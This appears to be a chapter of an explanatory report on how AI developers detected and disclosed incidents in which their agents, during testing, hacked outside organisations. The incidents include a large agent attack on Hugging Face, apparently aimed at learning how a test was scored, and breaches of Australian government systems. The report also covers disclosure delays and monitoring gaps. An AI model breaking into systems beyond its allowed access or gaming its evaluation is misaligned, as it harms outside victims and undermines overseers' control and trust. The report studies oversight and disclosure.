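The events in the table began as early as April, but all the developers learned of them within about four weeks of each other, probably because Hugging Face spoke up. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's admission and gave that admission as the reason. It found all three of its incidents by the following day, and on 27 July it told Irregular, whose test environment they involved. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers that month, so Anthropic's finding probably led to the discovery of the Google and Meta cases. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that the Meta incident involved the same fault in Irregular's environment. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026)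 adds that OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 4 August. OpenAI also found the Medicare incident while reviewing old records after the July attack.

Detection by one victim, Hugging Face, therefore seems to have prompted most of the self-reports in the table, and several of the five cases might otherwise still be unknown. This fits the first chapter's point that a second source can improve self-reports. It also means that the five cases are not independent tests of whether developers notice their own incidents.

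The speed of self-reporting also varied by company. Anthropic told those affected three days after it identified the incidents, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also apologised (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

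Kwon's explanation is plausible, since companies often want to be sure before they admit to something embarrassing. But some of the facts OpenAI was waiting for were in Australia, where staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had the server's logs and could have checked them a month sooner. By October OpenAI was faster. Kwon testified that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another break-in within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He credited real-time monitoring of models in training.

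Part of the delay was in Canberra. At 2.42 in the morning, OpenAI had emailed its warning to an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff first saw it in a daily check about 35 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on the 19th, nine days after the email. For disease outbreaks, the national focal points exist to receive such warnings. Australia had a safety institute, but OpenAI either did not know to contact it or did not think to.

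The breached agency did not rush to make the breach public either. On 18 September its head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to make the breach public "without mutual agreement". Agencies often want to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it, and by then the portal was offline. But, like the governments Dai describes, the agency had its own reasons to keep the breach private. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public less than two weeks before the hearing.

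The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

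OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and METR looked almost entirely at the last week. OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training and its own inquiry, so METR could not judge whether the company should have caught the problem sooner. Evidence about them came from OpenAI's report, published the same day. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR stated that no unmarked removal was important to its conclusions. METR knew that a harsh report might deter companies from inviting outsiders in again, and said this had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but not its substantive conclusions.

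### Incidents that nobody noticed

The table can include only incidents that a victim, a developer or a contractor noticed and that then became public. Most worryingly, the victims rarely noticed. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected nothing. Hugging Face did notice, but it is a technology company that monitors its systems with AI, and the attack on it was exceptionally large. A quiet intrusion into a small firm's website would probably go unnoticed.

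The five rows are also a small part of what is known. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. To find these incidents, it was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of records. No outsider could have done this review, because only OpenAI had the records.

In the table, a company that keeps poor logs, or does not want to read them, will therefore seem safer than OpenAI or Anthropic because it will have no incidents to disclose. A search that finds nothing is useful evidence only if outsiders know how thorough it was. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for intrusions into Australian government websites and found none. This is much better evidence than silence, but outsiders still have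 to rely on Anthropic's description of its own search.

OpenAI's very large review still missed some of its agents' activity. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI had disclosed one part of this activity in August, but researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go further. Two outside experts attributed the activity to OpenAI's agents because it resembled their known behaviour, a comparison Hugging Face could not make in July. Outsiders also identified other incidents, some of which OpenAI acknowledged only after third parties had reported them.

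Comparing the two searches could give a rough estimate of how many incidents remain hidden. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose that OpenAI's review finds 40 incidents and outsiders separately find 10, of which 4 are also on OpenAI's list. OpenAI has then found 40% of the incidents that outsiders know about. If it has found the same share of all incidents, the total is 100. The true number would probably be higher, because both searches tend to find the most conspicuous incidents, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. For a reliable estimate, outsiders would need OpenAI's full list and a careful record of what each side found before hearing from the other.

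### Abilities that nobody has used yet

An incident shows what a model can do, but usually some time after the model became able to do it. OpenAI's staff had warnings that outsiders lacked. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a team noticed the internet access in late May, and that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, since large companies receive many alerts that come to nothing. But if Hugging Face had received the same information in June, it could have tightened its defences two weeks before the attack, rather than learning what the models could do from the damage.

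An incident also shows only the least a model can do. Anthropic's models got into outside systems with basic techniques, so those cases show little about what the models could have done against a well-defended target. A model that stays within its instructions may be just as capable and cause no incident. Outsiders have no substitute for the developer's own tests, which are meant to find the upper limit of a model's ability.

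Intrusions are the easiest case for outsiders to detect, because computers keep logs and some victims check them. A model's help with a biological weapon would be far harder to detect, because the conversation would be on the developer's servers and the work would take place in a private laboratory. Unless the developer's monitoring caught the request, the first outsiders to notice might be doctors treating patients with an illness they could not identify, and they would have no reason to suspect that an AI model was involved.
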